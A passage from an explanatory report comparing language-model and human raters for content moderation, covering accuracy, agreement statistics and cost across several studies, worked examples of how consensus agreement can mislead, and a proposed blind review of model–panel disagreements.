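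| Rater | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 1,500 videos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

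The human score is not an independent measurement, because the reviewers produced the labels themselves and a senior colleague then checked a sample of them. Their F1 of 0.98 means that the senior colleague rarely changed a decision, while the models had to match decisions that someone else had made. A second team of reviewers, labelling the videos without seeing the first team's answers, would almost certainly have scored below 0.98. The study can't show how much lower that score would have been, or how much of the gap between people and models is real.

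The senior colleague did correct some mistakes. For example, a reviewer had left a video about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, out of the death and injury category, while all six models had correctly classified it as belonging there.

The models often made mistakes by associating a single word with the wrong category. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category. Two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer", and the Gemini models classified a video about sex toys as children's content. The models were generally less accurate in languages other than English.

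The way Levi and colleagues questioned the models may have added false positives. They broke each category into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and treated one "yes" as enough to flag the video. Each additional question gives a model another chance to flag a video wrongly, as happened with people in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment.

The cost comparison is more reliable than the accuracy comparison. Human review cost about 65 cents a video, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost about 2 cents. GPT-4o cost 15 times as much as Flash-Lite. It also had a lower F1 score, mainly because it missed 36% of the videos showing death, injury or conflict.

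### Two tests on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so outside researchers can compare models' decisions with those of a working platform. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three models that anyone can download and run on one consumer graphics card, along with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The raters had to decide whether a post was rude under Bluesky's one-sentence definition, which covers crude or disrespectful language "without constructive purpose".

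Two of the researchers labelled 520 posts that Bluesky had marked as rude and 786 random unlabelled posts. Any two of the human raters (Bluesky and the two researchers) agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky on 84% to 91%. Both ranges compare one rater with another, so the models don't get the unfair advantage of being scored against a majority vote. The downloadable models did about as well as the proprietary ones.

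These results are still weaker evidence than they look. A random post may lack a Bluesky label only because no moderator saw it. Microsoft's content filter also blocked 136 of the posts, about a tenth of the total, before GPT-5 could label them. The researchers counted each blocked post as a "rude" label, so GPT-5's score partly reflects the filter's decisions.

Chou and colleagues also report higher figures. For rudeness, the models found 95% to 98% of violations and correctly cleared 91% to 96% of permitted posts. These figures cover only posts on which Bluesky and both researchers agreed, which excludes most of the hard decisions that moderators have to make.

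Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models, from mid-2026, on ModerationBench, their set of 4,000 Bluesky posts. Two researchers assigned the reference labels (overall kappa 0.813), and a third settled disagreements. Bluesky keeps its moderators' detailed rules private, so the researchers combined its public guidelines with rules from Hive, a company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels automatically.

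On the 1,000 random posts, the results were:

| Rater | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times Bluesky's because it found two-thirds of the violations, while Bluesky missed seven in eight. But nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were not violations, whereas every post Bluesky had labelled was one. A platform that removes posts automatically might reasonably prefer Bluesky's results, and one that sends flagged posts to a person might prefer Gemini's. Bluesky also had to moderate all of its traffic, while the models only had to label the posts they were given.

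Only 27 of the random posts were violations, so each post changes recall by about four percentage points. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 differ in recall by two or three posts, while the gap in their precision is larger and more informative.

On the posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, all four models reached an F1 of 0.92. Flagging every post would have scored 0.91, because 84% of them were violations.

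The models performed better when given more of the policy. Given only short descriptions of the labels, they flagged far more posts than people did. Detailed rules roughly halved their flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a safety model, reached an F1 of only 0.14 on the random posts with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's. The general-purpose model it was built from reached 0.44. Training a model to recognise one fixed list of harms may make it worse at following a different list.

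ModerationBench used no professional moderators and has no separate human score. The two researchers initially disagreed on 31 posts in the random set, which gives a rough idea of how hard that set was. Even if both had independently flagged all 27 final violations, the F1 between their labels would be only 0.64, and it was probably lower. Gemini's score of 0.60 doesn't show that it matched the researchers, because it was measured against the settled labels. But the researchers' disagreement suggests that many of these posts would have divided careful people too.

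### Models that agree with one another

In a study of election posts, Wang and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.70 for the best combinations of models and 0.62 for the best sets of crowd workers. Both figures come from selected groups, but models also agreed with each other more than people did without that selection. The average kappa was 0.75 between two models and 0.43 between two people for conspiracy, 0.62 and 0.32 for hate speech, and 0.58 and 0.21 for speculation.

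This shows that the models were more consistent than the crowd workers, but not that they were right more often, because alpha measures only how much the models agreed with one another. The models may well share misreadings, since their makers train them on much of the same text.

The models' agreement with people was considerably lower. Against the majority of three crowd workers, individual models had these kappas:

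| Category | Average kappa between two models | Kappa between a model and the crowd majority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

The low figures don't prove the models wrong either, because the crowd workers agreed so little about speculation that their majority label is unreliable. Even a perfect rater would often have disagreed with it. To find out who was right, experts would have to label the disputed posts under the study's definitions.

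The paper's highest recall, 0.90, was for speculation, a label the models applied to between 33% and 59% of all posts. A rater who flags half of all posts will find many violations without much skill. The six models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025.

### Tests with no human baseline

Developers of labelling models often compare them only with other models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested two downloadable models that read a policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the golden labels for every policy.

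| Model | Texts labelled correctly under all policies |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the larger model before this training | 32.5% |

The percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. With ten policies and independent mistakes, a model would need to be right about 93% of the time on each policy to reach 46%. OpenAI doesn't report a human score under the same rule, so people might do better or worse. It warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

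Chakrabarti and colleagues compared their small CoPE model with GPT-4o, also without a human baseline. On their own test sets, CoPE had the higher F1 for hate speech (0.91 against 0.87), toxic speech (0.90 against 0.75) and sexual content (0.89 against 0.82), and the two tied on self-harm at 0.88. The largest gap was for harassment, where CoPE scored 0.73 and GPT-4o 0.30. Every post that GPT-4o flagged as harassment was a violation, but it flagged only 17% of the harassment violations in the test set.

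CoPE had an advantage in these tests because it was trained on other labels made with Binocular Labeling, the same method that produced the reference labels. It could learn the tendencies of the GPT-4-based labelling tool as well as the policies, while GPT-4o had only the policy text. On Ethos, a public hate speech dataset from outside the project, the two models tied at 0.84. That is still a good result for a model about 1% of the size of the largest ones, and it probably predicts CoPE's performance elsewhere better than results on the company's own datasets do.

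A model with a high average score can also fail completely on one kind of post. *Policy Over Purpose*, a November 2026 audit, tested moderation models on slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed, and scored the models against the majority label of human annotators. The safety model WildGuard had an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 37%, the lowest of any model tested. Models built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose ones.

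### The results side by side

| Study | Human baseline | Reference labels | Sample | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobi and colleagues | One professional reviewer; majority of three | Settled by experts | Golden sets for two policy areas | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Single models from 8.8 points of F1 below one reviewer to 2.4 above |
| Tian and colleagues | One professional reviewer; majority of three | Settled by experts | Adult-content golden set | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 | F1 from 6.8 points below one reviewer to 3.1 above; false positive rate up to 57 points higher |
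| Levi and colleagues | The reviewers who made the labels | Reviewers' labels, with a sample checked | 1,500 videos | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Llama 3.2 | F1 of 0.86 to 0.91, against 0.98 for people |
| Chou and colleagues | Bluesky and two researchers | Bluesky's labels | 1,306 posts, for rudeness | Three downloadable models, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | 84% to 91% agreement, against 83% to 92% between people |
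| Majumdar and colleagues | None | Two researchers, with a third settling disputes | 4,000 Bluesky posts | Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 | F1 of 0.41 to 0.60 on random posts |
| Wang and colleagues | Crowd workers | Majority of three crowd workers | 1,000 election posts | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Alpha of 0.70 between models and 0.62 between people |
| OpenAI | None | Golden labels | Internal test set | gpt-oss-safeguard, GPT-5 | 43% to 52% correct under all policies at once |
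| Chakrabarti and colleagues | None | A GPT-4-based tool, corrected by people | Test sets for several kinds of harm | CoPE, GPT-4o | CoPE's F1 from 0.73 to 0.91 |

These results differ largely because the human reviewers' scores differ. Zefr's reviewers had an F1 of 0.98, while Pinterest's reviewer had about 0.82 on adult content. A model with an F1 of 0.91 would score well below the reviewers in the first study and well above the one in the second. The share of violations was similar in both sets, so it can't explain the gap. Pinterest's posts were probably harder, because its experts deliberately choose unusual and borderline ones. Zefr's reviewers were also scored against their own decisions, unlike Pinterest's reviewer.

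## Why a model can match the consensus more often than the experts do

A model can match a panel's consensus more often than any expert on the panel does and still be less accurate than the panel. Voting removes most of the mistakes that individual experts make, so each expert sometimes differs from the consensus. A model that makes fewer mistakes than an individual expert will differ from the consensus less often than that expert does.

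### The calculation with independent experts

Suppose five experts each label 85% of posts correctly, and their mistakes are independent, so that one expert's mistake on a post doesn't make another's more likely (the figures are invented). Two experts give the same label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

The majority is right when at least three of the five are right:

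0.85⁵ + (5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15) + (10 × 0.85³ × 0.15²) = 97.3%

Now take a rater outside the panel who is right with probability q, and a consensus that is right with probability M. On a yes-or-no question, the two match when both are right or both are wrong:

qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

A sixth expert who is also right 85% of the time would match the consensus 83.1% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes would match it 87.9% of the time. An expert on the panel matches the consensus slightly more often than the sixth expert does, because their own vote helps decide it.

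| Rater | Matches the consensus | Is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert outside the panel | 83.1% | 85% |
| Expert on the panel | 85.6% | 85% |
| Model | 87.9% | 90% |
| The consensus itself | – | 97.3% |

The model scores higher than every expert in both columns, so here its higher agreement with the consensus does reflect greater accuracy. But the model is wrong on 10% of posts, while the consensus is wrong on only 2.7%. Replacing a single expert's review with the model would therefore reduce a platform's mistakes, but replacing the whole panel would nearly quadruple them.

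A panel member's own vote counts toward the consensus, so a model must be right about 87.6% of the time to match the consensus as often as a panel member who is right 85% of the time.

### Mistakes that the panel and the model share

People on a real panel often make the same mistakes, as the small gain from Pinterest's three-reviewer votes suggests.

Suppose a tenth of the posts fall under one clause, and all five experts have learned the opposite of what it means, so they permit what it prohibits and vice versa. Each expert still slips 15% of the time, and so mislabels 85% of these posts. The model slips 10% of the time, whether it reads the clause correctly or has picked up the experts' misreading.

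| | Nobody misreads the clause | Only the panel misreads it | The panel and the model misread it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two experts agree | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| A panel member matches the consensus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| The model matches the consensus | 87.9% | 80.3% | 87.9% |
| One expert is right | 85% | 78% | 78% |
| The consensus is right | 97.3% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| The model is right | 90% | 90% | 82% |

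The model matches the consensus more often when it copies the misreading (87.9%) than when it reads the clause correctly (80.3%), but it is right less often (82% rather than 90%). When it reads the clause correctly, it is more accurate than any of the experts and slightly more accurate than their consensus, even though it matches the consensus less often than any of them do.

The agreement figures in the top three rows are the same whether nobody misreads the clause or everybody does. A platform with only those figures couldn't tell whether its consensus was wrong on 3% of posts or 12%.

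A model can reproduce a panel's misreading of a clause in several ways. Its developers may train it on the panel's labels, include some of them in the prompt as examples, or revise the prompt until the model's labels match the panel's. Each revision that raises the match looks like progress, even if it teaches the model the experts' mistake. The model may also make the same mistake without the panel's labels if the clause's wording is easy to misread.

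Agreement statistics are poorly suited to finding such mistakes. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation* that researchers designed these statistics to check human labels, and that they work by detecting random errors, which differ from one person to the next and so appear as disagreement. A model's errors tend to be systematic. When Elangovan and colleagues ran the same model 20 times on each item, its labels had an alpha of 0.93 even on the items that divided people most, compared with 0.04 for the people's own labels on those items.

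### The judge that always wins

Calderon and colleagues proved that, under their Alternative Annotator Test, the optimal judge for labels such as "violation" and "permitted" is a model that predicts the majority vote on every item. Whichever person the test holds out, this model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does on every item, so its advantage rate is 100%.

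The proof considers two cases:

- **The held-out person voted with the majority.** The model gave the same label, so the two tie, and the test counts a tie for the model.
- **The held-out person dissented.** The majority's label had at least as many votes as the dissenter's. Holding out the dissenter removes one vote from the dissenter's label and none from the majority's, so the model now agrees with more of the remaining people than the dissenter does.

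The model therefore never loses to anyone. A similar proof covers numerical ratings, for which the optimal judge predicts the average rating.

This argument does not depend on which label is correct. In the example where the panel misreads a clause, a model that predicted every majority would have an advantage rate of 100% but be wrong on 12% of posts. A model that applied the policy perfectly would have a rate of about 92%, because it would agree with few or none of the experts on most posts under the misread clause. If nobody misread the clause, the perfect model's rate would be 99.8%, and the difference between the two models would hardly matter.

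This follows from an assumption that Calderon and colleagues state. They designed the main test for researchers who have no trusted labels, so the group's collective answer has to stand in for the truth. "Optimal" means optimal under that assumption, which is reasonable if the people are competent and don't share a misunderstanding.

The theorem also helps to explain why experts do worse than a good model. An expert can lose to the model only by dissenting from the majority, but some dissents are valuable. Calderon and colleagues note that in hate speech labelling, often only one sensitive annotator, frequently from an under-represented group, recognises that a post is offensive. They suggest giving such votes more weight when a task is subjective. Without that change, a model gets a perfect score if it always picks the majority's label over this annotator's.

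### "Better than an expert"

In the example with independent mistakes, the model really is more accurate than an expert. Under the formula there, a more accurate rater matches the consensus more often whenever the consensus is right more than half the time. But this holds only if the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A model tuned on the panel's labels doesn't meet that condition, and neither does an expert who trained alongside the panel.

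"An expert" can also mean an average score that no actual person got. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the average human score of 60 but loses to two of the three people. To support a claim that a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing it against known correct answers and counting how many individuals it beats.

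A platform that wants to know whether a model is better than its experts should therefore publish each expert's score against reference labels that neither the expert nor the model influenced. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models reason about moderation rules, partly does this. Its human scores come from experts who had no part in the final decisions on the items they were scored on, so their own votes could not raise their scores.

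### "A better estimate of the group's view"

A model may also be good at predicting what a group of people thinks on average, whether or not the group is right. The clearest evidence of this comes from *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024). The researchers had five models rate the safety of the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, the dataset on which Omar and colleagues compared models with different groups of raters. 112 crowd workers had rated the same conversations. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each model's or person's ratings and the share of people who had called each conversation unsafe. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

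| Rater | Correlation with the average of 112 people |
|---|---:|
| Median crowd worker | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, answering "safe" or "unsafe" after a written analysis | 0.59 |
| Average of three random crowd workers | 0.72 |

GPT-4 scored higher than about 81% of the individual crowd workers. The crowd average included 112 people, so one person's own vote made almost no difference to it, and the comparison is fair in that respect. The averages of two random halves of the crowd correlated at 0.95, so the crowd average was a very stable target.

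If the median worker is typical, the average of two workers should correlate with the whole group at about 0.64, and the average of three at about 0.72. These values match what Movva and colleagues found. GPT-4's correlation was 0.59, so it predicted the group's opinion better than most individual workers did, but less well than the average of two workers.

The prompt mattered a great deal. When GPT-4 rated a conversation without analysing it first, its correlation fell to 0.47, below the median worker's. When the models' ratings were reduced to "safe" or "unsafe", only three of the ten combinations of model and prompt did better than the median worker. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict the average more closely.

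GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most of the crowd considered unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot gave an innocuous response to someone who wanted medical, legal, financial or personal advice. The crowd seems to have disliked a chatbot giving such advice at all. GPT-4 also called 21 conversations unsafe that most of the crowd considered safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful one.

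Movva and colleagues attribute these differences to values, because the crowd's average was too stable for random error to explain them. To agree more with the crowd, GPT-4 would have had to be stricter about advice and more lenient about stereotypes. The crowd's votes can't establish whether that would be an improvement, because that depends on the policy.

Predicting a group's average is also different from predicting how its members differ. The researchers told GPT-4 how people had rated the conversations and asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. Its answers barely correlated with the real differences. The data were too limited to show whether GPT-4 agreed more closely with some groups than with others.

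A model's agreement with the average human rating also depends on which group supplies that average. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with those of three experts and 0.04 with those of five crowd workers.

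One crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers had not been rating at random. But their scores depended partly on which article a summary was about and hardly at all on which system had written it, whereas the experts' scores differed between systems. Narayanan also tried models of six sizes. The largest agreed with the experts much better than the smallest did (0.55 against 0.13), while agreement with the crowd stayed close to zero at every size. Even the experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did.

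Part of the difference between the panels may be procedural, because the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd workers rated once. Both panels also rated summaries rather than moderation decisions, so the result may not apply directly to moderation. Still, it is a strong reason to specify which people a model agrees with when reporting that it "agrees with people".

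### "Good at easy posts"

A model can also score highly on posts that almost everyone labels correctly. Suppose each expert is right on 95% of easy posts, which make up three-quarters of the total, and on 55% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 85%. If the experts err independently, a majority vote of five is right on 99.9% of the easy posts but only 59% of the hard ones. The panel's overall accuracy is then 89.7%, compared with 97.3% if all posts were equally hard.

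A model that is right on 98% of the easy posts and flips a coin for the hard ones would match the consensus on 85.9% of all posts, compared with 83.9% for an expert outside the panel. The model scores higher even though it adds nothing on the hard posts, where a platform most needs judgement. The expert is better on those posts, but this barely raises their agreement with the consensus, because the consensus there is only a little better than chance.

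Elangovan and colleagues looked for this effect by grouping items by how many people had agreed on the label. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people had labelled each item by whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the model's label, the researchers took the majority of 20 answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024.

| People who chose the majority label | Share of items | People's match with the majority | Model's match with the majority | Alpha between people | Alpha between the model and the majority |
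|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All five | 58% | 100% | 89% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 80% | 78% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 60% | 61% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| All items | 100% | 88% | 82% | 0.70 | 0.72 |

By alpha, the model looks slightly better than people over all items. It seems far ahead on items where people disagreed but falls behind on those where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create the illusion that models approximate the human majority.

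The noise is only part of the explanation, because the two alphas measure different things. The human alpha measures how well people agree with one another, while the model's alpha measures how well it agrees with their majority, which is easier to match. The raw percentages compare both with the majority, and there the model has almost no lead in any row. That comparison also favours the people, because their own votes helped to decide the majority.

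The first row is also unfair to the model. People matched the majority on 100% of those items only because the researchers selected items on which all five agreed. A sixth person would have disagreed with the five on some of them. In the first example, where five experts are each right 85% of the time, a sixth equally good expert would match only about 85% of the panel's unanimous decisions.

The model gave a different answer on 11% of the items on which five people agreed, and on 20% of such items in a similar dataset, SNLI. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain those answers, so they are a good place to look for the model's own mistakes. Agreement on split items is little evidence of skill, because when two people disagree about a yes-or-no item, any answer matches one of them.

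In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) made a similar separation using 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to a 2024 state election in Saxony, Germany. People answered five questions about each post. They agreed well on whether it was political (alpha 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), but less well on whether it was intolerant (0.48) and on two questions about what kind of entertainment it offered (0.55 and 0.38). The researchers tested three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, two model families from early 2025.

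They scored the first two questions against the majority label. For the other three, they asked each model five times and compared the share of "yes" answers with the share of people who said yes. The Brier score used here is the average squared difference between the two shares, so lower is better.

| Model | Political (F1) | About Saxony (F1) | Intolerant (Brier) | Sensational or amusing (Brier) | Thought-provoking (Brier) |
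|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, small | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, medium | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 3, large | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, small | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, medium | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, large | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

According to the paper's abstract, larger models tended to do best where people agreed but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed. The results only partly support this. On the two high-agreement questions, large Qwen was the best of its family, but large Gemma did no better than medium Gemma. On the three disputed questions, medium Gemma usually matched or beat large Gemma, but large Qwen was the best of its family on two.

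The exception was intolerance, the question closest to content moderation, on which the medium-sized model did best in both families. This result comes from two model families and one dataset, so it is weak evidence of a general rule about size. It is better evidence that a model's score on clear questions doesn't predict its score on disputed ones.

The entertainment scores are also worse than they look. A model that answered yes half the time on every question would have a Brier score of at most 0.25. No model beat that on the first entertainment question, and only large Qwen did on the second. The researchers suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them too confident, so they give the same answer every time even when people are split. They also suspect that models and people sometimes relied on hashtags instead of understanding the video, which would make the high-agreement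 questions easier than they seem.

Some tests leave out the hard posts. *RuleSafe-VL* removes any case to which reviewers can't assign a stable label without unsupported assumptions. This makes its labels easier to defend, but a high score doesn't show how a model would handle the excluded cases. A platform that keeps such cases and scores them separately should also report how often an expert outside the panel matches the consensus on them.

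### Second looks that favour the model

Grossman, Mensah and Stamos interviewed 16 students from a 2024 Stanford University course on trust and safety, the field concerned with preventing harmful uses of online services. They found that when a student and a model disagreed about a label, closer analysis often supported the model. The students had worked in groups to build moderation bots for the chat platform Discord, most of them with OpenAI's models, to detect harms such as scams, cyberbullying and hate speech.

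This observation shows that human labels are worth rechecking before a disagreement is counted as the model's mistake, but it can't show that the models were more accurate than the students. The finding comes from what students remembered in interviews, with no count of how many disagreements they reviewed or how often they decided the model was right. Only 16 of 161 students took part. They also knew the model's answer when they reviewed the disagreements, and they had built the bots themselves.

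The original labels were sometimes crude, too. One group labeled a text a scam if it came from a Reddit forum about scams and innocent if it came from a forum about investing. A model that disagreed with such a label might easily be right, but that wouldn't show it was better than a careful reviewer.

One student recalled finding, after many such disagreements, that the model "was also right". The word "also" suggests that both labels were defensible. If so, the rule was unclear or the post was borderline, and neither the student nor the model had made a clear mistake.

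*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a more formal second look, at labels for *hallucinations* (statements a model has made up). Two of the paper's authors first relabelled the disputed items independently, then discussed them after seeing the original labels and two models' predictions. If they still disagreed, the final label was decided by a majority of five: the original label, one from each author and one from each model. The models' own predictions therefore counted for two of the five votes on whether they were right, and when those predictions matched, agreement from one author was enough for a majority. The first, independent round was a fairer test than the final result.

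### A blind review of the disagreements

A platform can test whether its model is more accurate than its panel by sending the posts on which they disagree to new experts who don't know who gave which label. When the model and the panel agree on a yes-or-no question, both are right or both are wrong, so those posts don't affect which is more accurate. The model is more accurate only if it is right on more than half of the posts on which they disagree.

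1. **Collect the posts** on which the model and the consensus differ, or a random sample if there are too many. Mix in a random sample of posts on which they agree, so that reviewers can't assume that every post is disputed.
2. **Choose new experts** who were not on the panel and did not help to write the model's prompt. Give them the policy and everything the first panel could see.
3. **Hide all previous labels**, the model's explanations and the reason for choosing each post.
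4. **Have each expert label every post independently**, name the clause that decided it, and say whether the other label would also be defensible.
5. **Ask the policy's author to rule** on posts that still divide the new experts, and on any clause that keeps recurring among the disagreements.
6. **Reveal the earlier labels** and count how often the new decision supports the model and how often it supports the panel.

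Recent studies use parts of this procedure. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts labelled contested cases without seeing any model's prediction or the label that led researchers to select the case. They also explained their choices, and a model used the explanations to revise the written definitions.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a blind review comparing two model judges, JEV and GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers worked from a set of 990 items without seeing the existing labels. They examined every item that either judge had apparently got wrong, and a sample of those that both had apparently got right. On one group of 69 disagreements, the human reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, so errors in the original labels could not explain JEV's lower score on that group. The paper also warns that a model reviewer may fail in the same ways as the models being tested, which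 is a good reason to keep models off the fresh panel.

The next table applies the check to 1,000 posts from the earlier example of the misread clause:

| Posts out of 1,000 | Nobody misreads the clause | Only the panel misreads it | The panel and the model misread it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model and panel disagree | 121 | 197 | 121 |
| – the model is right | 24 | 109 | 31 |
| – the panel is right | 97 | 88 | 90 |
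| Model and panel agree but are wrong | 3 | 12 | 90 |

If nobody misreads the clause, the model matches the consensus more often than any expert does, but when the model and the panel disagree, the panel is right four times out of five. If only the panel misreads the clause, the model looks worse than the experts but is right in 55% of its disagreements with the panel.

If both misread it, their shared mistakes are among the 879 posts on which the model and the panel agree, so reviewing only the disagreements would give almost no sign of the problem. The sample of agreed posts in step 1 should reveal it, because about a tenth of the labels on those 879 posts are wrong.

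All of this depends on the new experts reading the clause correctly. If they had the same training as the first panel, they would probably repeat its mistake. If the first panel misreads the clause and the model does not, a fresh panel of five with the same misreading would side with the model on about 26 of the 197 disagreements, although the model is right on 109. The author should therefore rule on recurring clauses even when the fresh experts are unanimous.

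A fresh panel may also fail to reach a clear answer. Majumdar and colleagues showed annotators posts on which two models had disagreed about Bluesky's rules. When one model had labeled a post rude and the other safe, the annotators agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. One model had more often cited the policy's definition of rudeness, while the other had more often cited the exceptions. More votes wouldn't resolve that kind of dispute, but stating in the policy which part takes priority might.

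For such posts, it is important to ask whether the other label is defensible, as in step 4. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people must choose one answer, those who find both reasonable may choose differently from a model. Suppose four of five experts think a post could reasonably go either way, but all four choose "permitted" when forced to decide. A model that chooses "violation" then appears to contradict a strong consensus, though most of the experts would have accepted its answer.

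Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The model they selected using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating. A platform should therefore count disagreements separately when both answers are defensible, and not score either side as correct.

The review also needs enough posts to distinguish a real lead from chance. If the model and the panel were equally accurate, a 97 to 24 split over 121 disagreements would be very unlikely, but a 109 to 88 split over 197 could plausibly occur by chance. The platform would need more than 300 disagreements to be reasonably sure that a 55% share was a real lead. To find that many, it would need both the panel and the model to label about 1,700 posts, with five experts reviewing each one.

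## Handing decisions to model raters and checking them

A platform that has tested a model still has to decide how much authority to give it. Each of the main arrangements leaves different mistakes unnoticed:

| Arrangement | What people do | Mistakes that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises, for example by highlighting suspicious words | Decide every post | Bad advice that a reviewer follows |
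| The model decides clear cases and escalates the rest | Decide the posts the model is unsure about | Confident mistakes |
| The model decides alone | Hear appeals | Missed violations, and wrongful removals that nobody appeals |

A model that decides only the clear cases needs a confidence score. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a study at Google, used the probability that the model gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a comment broke a policy. A platform might use such a score to permit posts below 5%, remove posts above 95% and send the rest to a person. It should choose these cut-offs using posts with reference labels, because the model may be wrong about more than 5% of the posts it scores at 95%.

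Escalation also leaves reviewers with a harder mix of posts. In the earlier example, experts are right on 95% of easy posts and 55% of hard ones, and three-quarters of posts are easy. If a model handles two-thirds of the easy posts, the experts' accuracy drops from 85% to 75%, though they are as skilled as before. Comparing the model's accuracy on the posts it handles with the experts' accuracy on the rest would make the model look much better than it is.

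### Google's test of models that support reviewers

Thomas and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023 that is now several generations old. Their 50,000 English comments included 10,000 violations of each of four policies and 10,000 permitted comments, all labelled by Google's reviewers. For each policy, they simulated a queue in which half the comments were violations:

| Policy | Permitted comments the model could clear while passing on 99% of violations | Violations it could remove with 95% precision | Accuracy if it decided everything |
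|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech | 75% | 61% | 91% |
| Violent extremism | 55% | 83% | 91% |
| Harassment | 71% | 49% | 90% |
| Election misinformation | 98% | 99.7% | 98% |

If only 10% of the items in a queue were violations, precision for hate speech would fall from 95% to about 69% at the same error rates. The platform would need a higher cut-off and would remove fewer violations automatically.

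The researchers also tried using the model to find reviewers' mistakes. The model disagreed with the original label in 7.4% of decisions, and the researchers re-examined 400 of those. They agreed with the original reviewer on 48% and with the model on 42%, and lacked the context to judge the rest. These figures are rough, because the researchers were not trained reviewers and saw less context than the original reviewers had. The figures still support sending disagreements to another person instead of automatically accepting either label.

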